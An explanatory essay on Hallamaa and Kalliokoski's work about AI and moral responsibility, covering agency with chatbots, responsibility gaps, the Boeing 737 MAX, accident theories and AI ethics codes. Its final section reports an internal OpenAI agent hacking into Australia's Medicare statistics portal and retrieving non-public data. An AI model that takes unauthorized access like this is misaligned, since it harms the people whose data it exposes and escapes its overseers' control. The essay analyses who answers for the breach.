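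Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also cite a study of how people come across when they talk to an AI. In *The media inequality*, Mou and Xu (2017) collected six users' first conversations with a human acquaintance and with Little Ice, a Microsoft chatbot with the persona of a cheeky teenage girl, on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Each of 245 readers rated one user's two conversations on seven-point scales, without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The users seemed more agreeable (4.37 against 3.84) and conscientious (4.29 against 3.80) with the human than with the chatbot, and they told the human more about themselves.

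Six people are too few to support a general conclusion, and being short with a cheeky chatbot is weak evidence of whether someone feels responsible. Mou and Xu found no significant difference between the chatbot and the human on control over the conversation, the measure closest to agency. Zhou and colleagues also did not find that people generally disclose less to artificial partners.

Zhou and colleagues did find lower moral engagement, with people acting less morally towards artificial partners and feeling less guilt. Of recent results, this one best fits Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's worry, but it has an innocent explanation. A person who feels little guilt about cheating a chatbot may simply think that it cannot be hurt. It would be more serious if the receptionist cared less about her patients because she worked with software, but the pooled result does not separate how people treat their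 partners from how they treat third parties.

People now often use AI by giving it instructions, a kind of use that Didion and colleagues studied. In their second experiment, 50 people played a game in which they pressed an arrow key, a computer voice repeated "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. People tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel they caused the effect, so the researchers asked the players to estimate the intervals. The players underestimated the interval between the key press and the voice, but not the one between the voice and the movement. By this measure, they had no instinctive feeling of having moved the character.

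When the researchers asked them directly, however, players who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused the movement. If they had only pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random, they mostly said they had not. These answers are easier to interpret than the timing result, which is open to question because the second interval began with the computer's voice and no players moved the character directly for comparison. People who thought about it recognized their part in what the computer did on their instructions, and Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage such reflection.

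How much users specify may also affect their sense of agency in ordinary work. In an experiment in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people felt less agency and control when they replied to emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote without AI or prompted it themselves.

### Skill, feeling and responsibility

Losing a skill, feeling less responsible and being less responsible are different things. Suppose a doctor has used detection software for a year. One morning it is down, and she misses an adenoma she would have spotted a year earlier. She has lost some skill, and she may feel less responsible because the software usually catches adenomas. But neither fact excuses her. People blame a driver whose eyesight has worsened if he puts off getting glasses and drives anyway. Whether the doctor is to blame depends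 partly on whether she could have known that her skill was declining and whether her hospital gave her a chance to practise.

A person can also be less responsible without losing any skill. If the hospital forbids the doctor to overrule the software and the software misses a growth she saw, she had little control over the outcome, however guilty she feels. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people can feel in control when they are not, and can fail to feel in control when they play a central part in what happens.

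AI systems also change how people judge others' responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. On a seven-point scale, ratings of human responsibility fell from 5.56 when the AI's part was small to 3.87 when it was large, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The readers may have been right to hold the human less responsible, because the scenarios also varied how much authority the person had. But if Hallamaa and Kalliokoski are correct, the AI cannot be responsible, so the responsibility that readers assigned to it must belong to people outside the scenario, such as those who chose the system, or to nobody.

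Hallamaa and Kalliokoski claim only that working with AI may weaken the conditions that support the *feeling* of moral responsibility. They think this matters because being responsible includes acknowledging one's role in a moral community. People who no longer feel responsible may stop checking their work or apologizing for mistakes, although others are still entitled to expect both.

### AI aids that strengthen moral agency

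Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025) that AI can strengthen moral agency as well as weaken it. The group includes Hakli and Mäkelä, whose argument against machine responsibility Hallamaa and Kalliokoski had adopted. Telakivi and colleagues discuss "AI-extenders", devices that do a substantial part of their user's thinking. They hold that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to deliberate about what to do in the light of moral reasons, and must be motivated and able to act on that deliberation.

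In one of their examples, Mari has a personality disorder so severe that she cannot control her impulses enough to choose freely. A smart shirt helps her control them, so she becomes responsible for conduct that nobody could fairly have blamed her for before. Reko is already a moral agent, but he has too much to do, so he lets an AI assistant plan his days, suggest his replies and tell him which tasks to drop. Eventually he feels he is no longer in charge, and Telakivi and colleagues judge that he has lost full control of his choices.

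Hallamaa and Kalliokoski are inclined to count the shirt as part of what makes Mari an agent, but the assistant as something that gets in Reko's way, because they think whatever gives someone the capacities of a moral agent belongs to that agent. This reasoning is awkward to apply to Reko's assistant, which helped him at first and took over later. The same device would have to have been part of him and then become an obstacle.

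It is also unclear how much responsibility Reko has lost. He chose the assistant and could stop using it, though Telakivi and colleagues warn that such devices can be addictive and that unused abilities may weaken. If he knew the risks and the assistant drops his daughter's football match from his schedule, she can still reasonably blame him for missing it.

Both devices are hypothetical, so the examples cannot show how common either effect is. In their 2020 paper, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski say that AI is meant to enhance human agency, but when they apply their three conditions, they describe almost only losses. To show that AI weakens agency overall, they would need to weigh those losses against gains like Mari's.

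### Efficiency and fragility

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski acknowledge more of AI's benefits in the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence can optimise life, but we should accept human fragility*, an interview from after Kalliokoski's doctorate. Hallamaa says that a satellite navigation system is more patient than a human map reader, and that a care-home chatbot will answer a question from a resident with dementia however often they repeat it. But the chatbot cannot share the resident's memories. Kalliokoski thinks that people's imperfections and the friction between them bind them together and help them grow, and that an AI partner designed to meet every need could not do this.

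Kalliokoski also worries that AI software increases the pressure to be efficient. People who hand over more data get more efficient services, and Kalliokoski asks whether those who refuse will receive worse services or count for less as persons. The 2020 paper was about systems that influence people without their knowledge, but someone who refuses to share health data may know exactly what the system does and still be worse off for refusing. Kalliokoski nonetheless sees room for resistance and mentions digital detoxes and bans on mobile phones in schools.

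The interview also shows more clearly how AI might weaken the institutions that support dignity. If people who need public care can reach only a machine or a call-back service, those who can go elsewhere will. Hallamaa fears they may then become less willing to pay taxes for the public services that everyone else still depends on.

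## Who answers for harm: designers, users and institutions

People have to answer for harm if machines cannot be responsible for it. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrote in 2020 that responsibility gaps become more likely as AI spreads, because complex systems that learn make it harder to tell who deserves praise or blame. They thought the remedy was to reassess human moral agency rather than blame machines, and warned that lists of ethical principles would not be enough.

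The 2020 paper contains little of that reassessment. In the example of the appointment queue, patients rightly blame whoever designed the code, but Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do not mention the clinic that commissioned the software. They conclude that it is "our duty" to develop AI for morally good ends, but give no rule for dividing that responsibility. A programmer, a hospital director and a patient could all agree with the conclusion and each leave the work to the others. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's work of 2021 and 2022 partly addresses this problem, mainly by turning from individuals to organizations.

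### How responsibility gaps arise

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control a computer system's behaviour, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of responsibility require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known what her action might lead to, and was free to choose that action. Developers who cannot predict what their system will do may lack both control and knowledge.

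Responsibility can also be hard to place when many people contribute to a harm, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses that contributed to three deaths. The software had errors, the manufacturer had tested it poorly, and nobody followed up accident reports properly. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she ignored them and failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Perhaps none of these failings would have been fatal without the others.

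Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's definition of a responsibility gap covers two different cases. If a company has lost its test records, someone may be to blame although nobody can find out who. Better record-keeping would help investigators identify that person. But if everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something unforeseeable, there may be nobody to blame, however good the records are.

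### The Boeing 737 MAX

Hallamaa, Haikarainen and Kalliokoski (2021), in *Tekoälyteknologiat ja turvallisuus* ("AI technologies and safety"), discuss two accidents in which many people had a part. Citing the 2020 paper, they argue that AI systems change human life more than mechanical devices do, because people have to build these systems into their own activities. They then ask what makes such technology safe.

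Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in autumn 2018 and spring 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor had disrupted the computerized flight controls. The pilots could not work out what was wrong because they did not know about changes Boeing had made to the controls when it updated the aircraft. Authorities grounded nearly 400 aircraft for more than 20 months.

Hallamaa and colleagues draw on a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives that looked beyond the broken part and the two crews who failed to cope with it. Boeing was competing fiercely for market share and wanted to cut costs and speed up technical checks. It also wanted to spare its customers expensive extra pilot training, so it did not tell them about the changes and could present the aircraft as essentially the same as before. Its engineers had made mistaken assumptions about the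 technology, its managers avoided openness, and the public authorities supervised the company poorly.

Hallamaa and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole socio-technical system, so better technology alone cannot secure it. They call safety emergent, meaning that it is more than the sum of the safety measures and can be seen in how people and machines adapt to problems together. In aviation, computers now handle most of the routine work, and the crew are the last safeguard in situations that no rule covers. Boeing relied on the crew to handle such situations but withheld information they needed to do so.

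Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's article does not divide up the blame, but the ordinary conditions of responsibility help to do so. The pilots were at the controls but are excused because they could not have known what the system was doing. The managers who kept the changes quiet are not excused, because they kept the pilots from knowing. The regulators did not design the system, but it was their job to check it.

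These judgments are possible because the flight controls followed fixed rules that people had written, so the accidents did not involve the kind of gap Matthias described. The case is strong evidence that an organization can obscure responsibility without any machine learning, but weaker evidence about harm from systems that learn.

### Two theories of accidents

Hallamaa (2021) proposes in *What Could Safety Research Contribute to Technology Design?* that AI designers learn from a century of safety research. Two of the approaches Hallamaa recommends, Normal Accident Theory and the study of High Reliability Organizations, differ on whether people can prevent disasters in complex systems.

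The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first theory in his book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that a technology is prone to disaster if its parts interact in ways its operators cannot foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. When a university's boiler fails, the lecture rooms get cold. In a nuclear plant, however, a stuck valve and a misleading indicator light can together damage the reactor within hours. Perrow called such accidents normal because he expected systems of this kind to produce them sooner or later, however careful the operators were.

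Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and other researchers were more hopeful. They studied organizations that run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. People in these organizations treat small failures as warnings and let whoever knows most about a problem deal with it, regardless of rank. On a carrier, a junior sailor who reports a missing tool can halt flights until someone finds it.

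If Perrow is right about a technology, the people who chose to build and run it are most responsible for an accident, because no later care would have kept it safe for ever. If Roberts and Weick are right, managers who ran it badly bear more of the responsibility. The 737 MAX accidents look like the result of bad management, since engineers could have foreseen a faulty sensor and Boeing could have informed the pilots. Trading programs that react to one another within milliseconds are closer to what Perrow had in mind.

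Pressure to save time and money is normal even in well-run organizations. In *Conflicting values*, written for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards, Hallamaa applies Erik Hollnagel's efficiency–thoroughness trade-off to AI: people never have the resources to be as quick and as careful as possible at once, and the greater the risk, the more they should favour care.

### Principles and practice

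Governments and companies have tried to make AI ethical by publishing principles for designers to apply. In *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski (2022) think this approach rests on a mistaken picture of applied ethics, in which people solve practical problems by deducing answers from general values. Their main example is the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI by a European Commission expert group. The guidelines begin with ideals and work down to checklists.

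One of their reasons is that codes of ethics seem to have little effect. They cite an experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018), who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios involving ethical decisions. The researchers told one group to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and found no meaningful difference between that group's answers and those of a control group.

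The result counts against giving developers a code without enforcing it. It is less informative about codes backed by penalties, because nobody in the experiment could lose a job or a licence by ignoring the code. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski themselves mention this lack of enforcement, which offers an explanation of why codes have failed that doesn't involve deduction.

Their other reason comes from bioethics. If bioethicists deduced their advice from moral theories, those with different theories should give different advice, and those who share a theory should agree. In practice neither happens. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both advise doctors to turn off a ventilator, while two utilitarians disagree about it. Critics in the 1980s wanted to start from particular cases instead, but describing a case does not settle what anyone ought to do. Many bioethicists therefore adopted moderately general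 principles, such as respect for autonomy, and methods for adjusting principles and judgments about cases to fit each other.

This is a good argument against deduction, but the bioethicists kept their principles. They also gained power that the writers of AI guidelines lack, since medical researchers must now submit their projects for ethical review before starting them. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski note this success but worry that a bioethicist who works for a hospital or a drug company may come to suggest small improvements when she should object to the whole project. The same could happen to ethicists at AI companies. Still, the history of bioethics supports compulsory review at least as well as it supports a new method.

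Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recommend four practical resources: systems theory, safety research, impact assessment and the theory of change. Suppose a city buys software that flags families in difficulty so that social workers can visit them sooner. Systems theory can be used to examine how the software, the staff and the city's rules affect one another. Safety research offers ways to learn from mistakes, such as a visit that came too late. Impact assessment covers which families the software helped or harmed, and who or what caused those effects.

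Planners who use a theory of change, a term Carol Weiss introduced in 1995, work backwards from the desired result and state every assumption. If a city uses software to flag families so that social workers can visit them earlier, one assumption is that the social workers have free hours. If they have none, the software will still flag families, but nobody will visit them. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski do not use the method to assign responsibility, but it could help by showing that the city council, rather than the programmer, has to answer for the missing visits in this case.

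Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also hope to persuade companies that ethical conduct is profitable. Safety researchers did this by showing how much money companies lose through neglect, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski expect that ignoring safety will soon cost more than investing in it. That depends on whether the company itself bears the cost. Boeing lost money when its aircraft were grounded, but only after 346 people had died. A lender whose software wrongly rejects poor applicants may never lose money by it unless a regulator or a court makes it pay, so the argument from self-interest needs the support of laws.

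### Holding everyone accountable

Luciano Floridi proposed a simpler rule in his 2016 article *Faultless responsibility* for harms that result from many acts, each harmless in itself. For example, a thousand drivers follow a navigation app through a village, and an ambulance gets stuck behind them. Under his rule, everyone whose act helped cause the delay is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, although there can be grounds to excuse them. He adapted the idea from strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if it took care.

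Hallamaa and Kalliokoski place Floridi among the writers who rely on individuals to act morally, and they doubt that relying on individuals will change much in companies where designers work under pressure. They underrate his proposal, which would give the drivers, the application's makers and the village council a reason to change how they work together. But the proposal is weak on fairness. Applying it to the 737 MAX would mean holding the pilots fully responsible at first and only then considering whether to excuse them, so it is a better basis for compensation and repair than for blame.

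Other philosophers deny that there is a gap to fill. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, accepts that AI creates a serious problem about responsibility but describes it as too many people being responsible rather than none. This describes the Boeing case well. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the older question of whether groups can be responsible. If so, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski were right to turn to organizations, and the novelty of AI matters less than they suggested in 2020.

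Neither argument rules out an unforeseeable harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) includes an argument that autonomous systems need not cause responsibility gaps, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, likewise challenges the assumption that machines which cannot be responsible threaten the practice of holding people responsible. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as a tree falling in a storm, but the comparison is imperfect because people choose to deploy AI systems. A company that knowingly releases an unpredictable system may be unable to foresee a particular harm, but it can foresee that some harm will occur, and it can answer for taking that risk.

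### Blame within a system

On the 2020 account, praise and blame help hold a moral community together, but a systems view seems to leave no one to praise or blame. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrote in 2022 that socio-technical systems have properties that nobody can derive from the individual parts. If a crash results from how a sensor, a training budget and an inspection schedule affect one another, it may seem that no one caused it.

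Even when an outcome emerges from a whole system, some of the contributions to it can be wrong in themselves. Boeing's managers would have wronged the pilots by keeping them uninformed even if no aircraft had crashed. The systems view does give a reason to stop blaming whoever was nearest when things went wrong, but a person can still be responsible for her part in how a system works without being responsible for everything it does.

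Just Culture, the remaining approach that Hallamaa recommends, is a way of deciding when blame is deserved. The psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people report safety problems but also know what conduct is unacceptable. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because two bottles look alike should be able to report it without fear, so that the hospital can change the labels, but a nurse who turns up drunk should expect to be disciplined. One test is whether a colleague with the same training might well have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the nurse mostly discourages others from reporting.

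Sidney Dekker and Hugh Breakey (2016) connected Just Culture with restorative justice, which starts from who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. This fits well with Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's 2020 account, in which responsibility means acknowledging one's role and doing one's share. It also gives people a task after an accident that no software could do for them. But a weakened sense of agency could interfere, since someone who feels the machine was in charge may not think it is her job to report a near miss.

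Just Culture therefore preserves blame within a systems view, but it works best for people like nurses and pilots, who act under pressure inside an organization that can investigate fairly. Boeing's managers had time to think. The test rightly protects a nurse whose peers would have done the same, but it would also wrongly protect those managers if their counterparts at rival companies would have done the same. Just Culture also does not settle how to divide blame among an engineer who made a bad assumption, a manager who hid a change and a regulator who missed both.

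### The Medicare breach

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's account can also be applied to a case from 2026, though the application is not theirs. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending on 19 June when it hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, and the agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed the company and called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that he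 told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to inform the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and its response. The 2020 account supports holding the company responsible rather than the agent, because the agent could not acknowledge a wrong or commit itself to doing better. But the account concerns individual people, so it does not settle whether the company is to blame in its own right or only through particular employees. Australia's government has agreed to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prosecutors could then hold a company to account without first finding an engineer who intended the breach.
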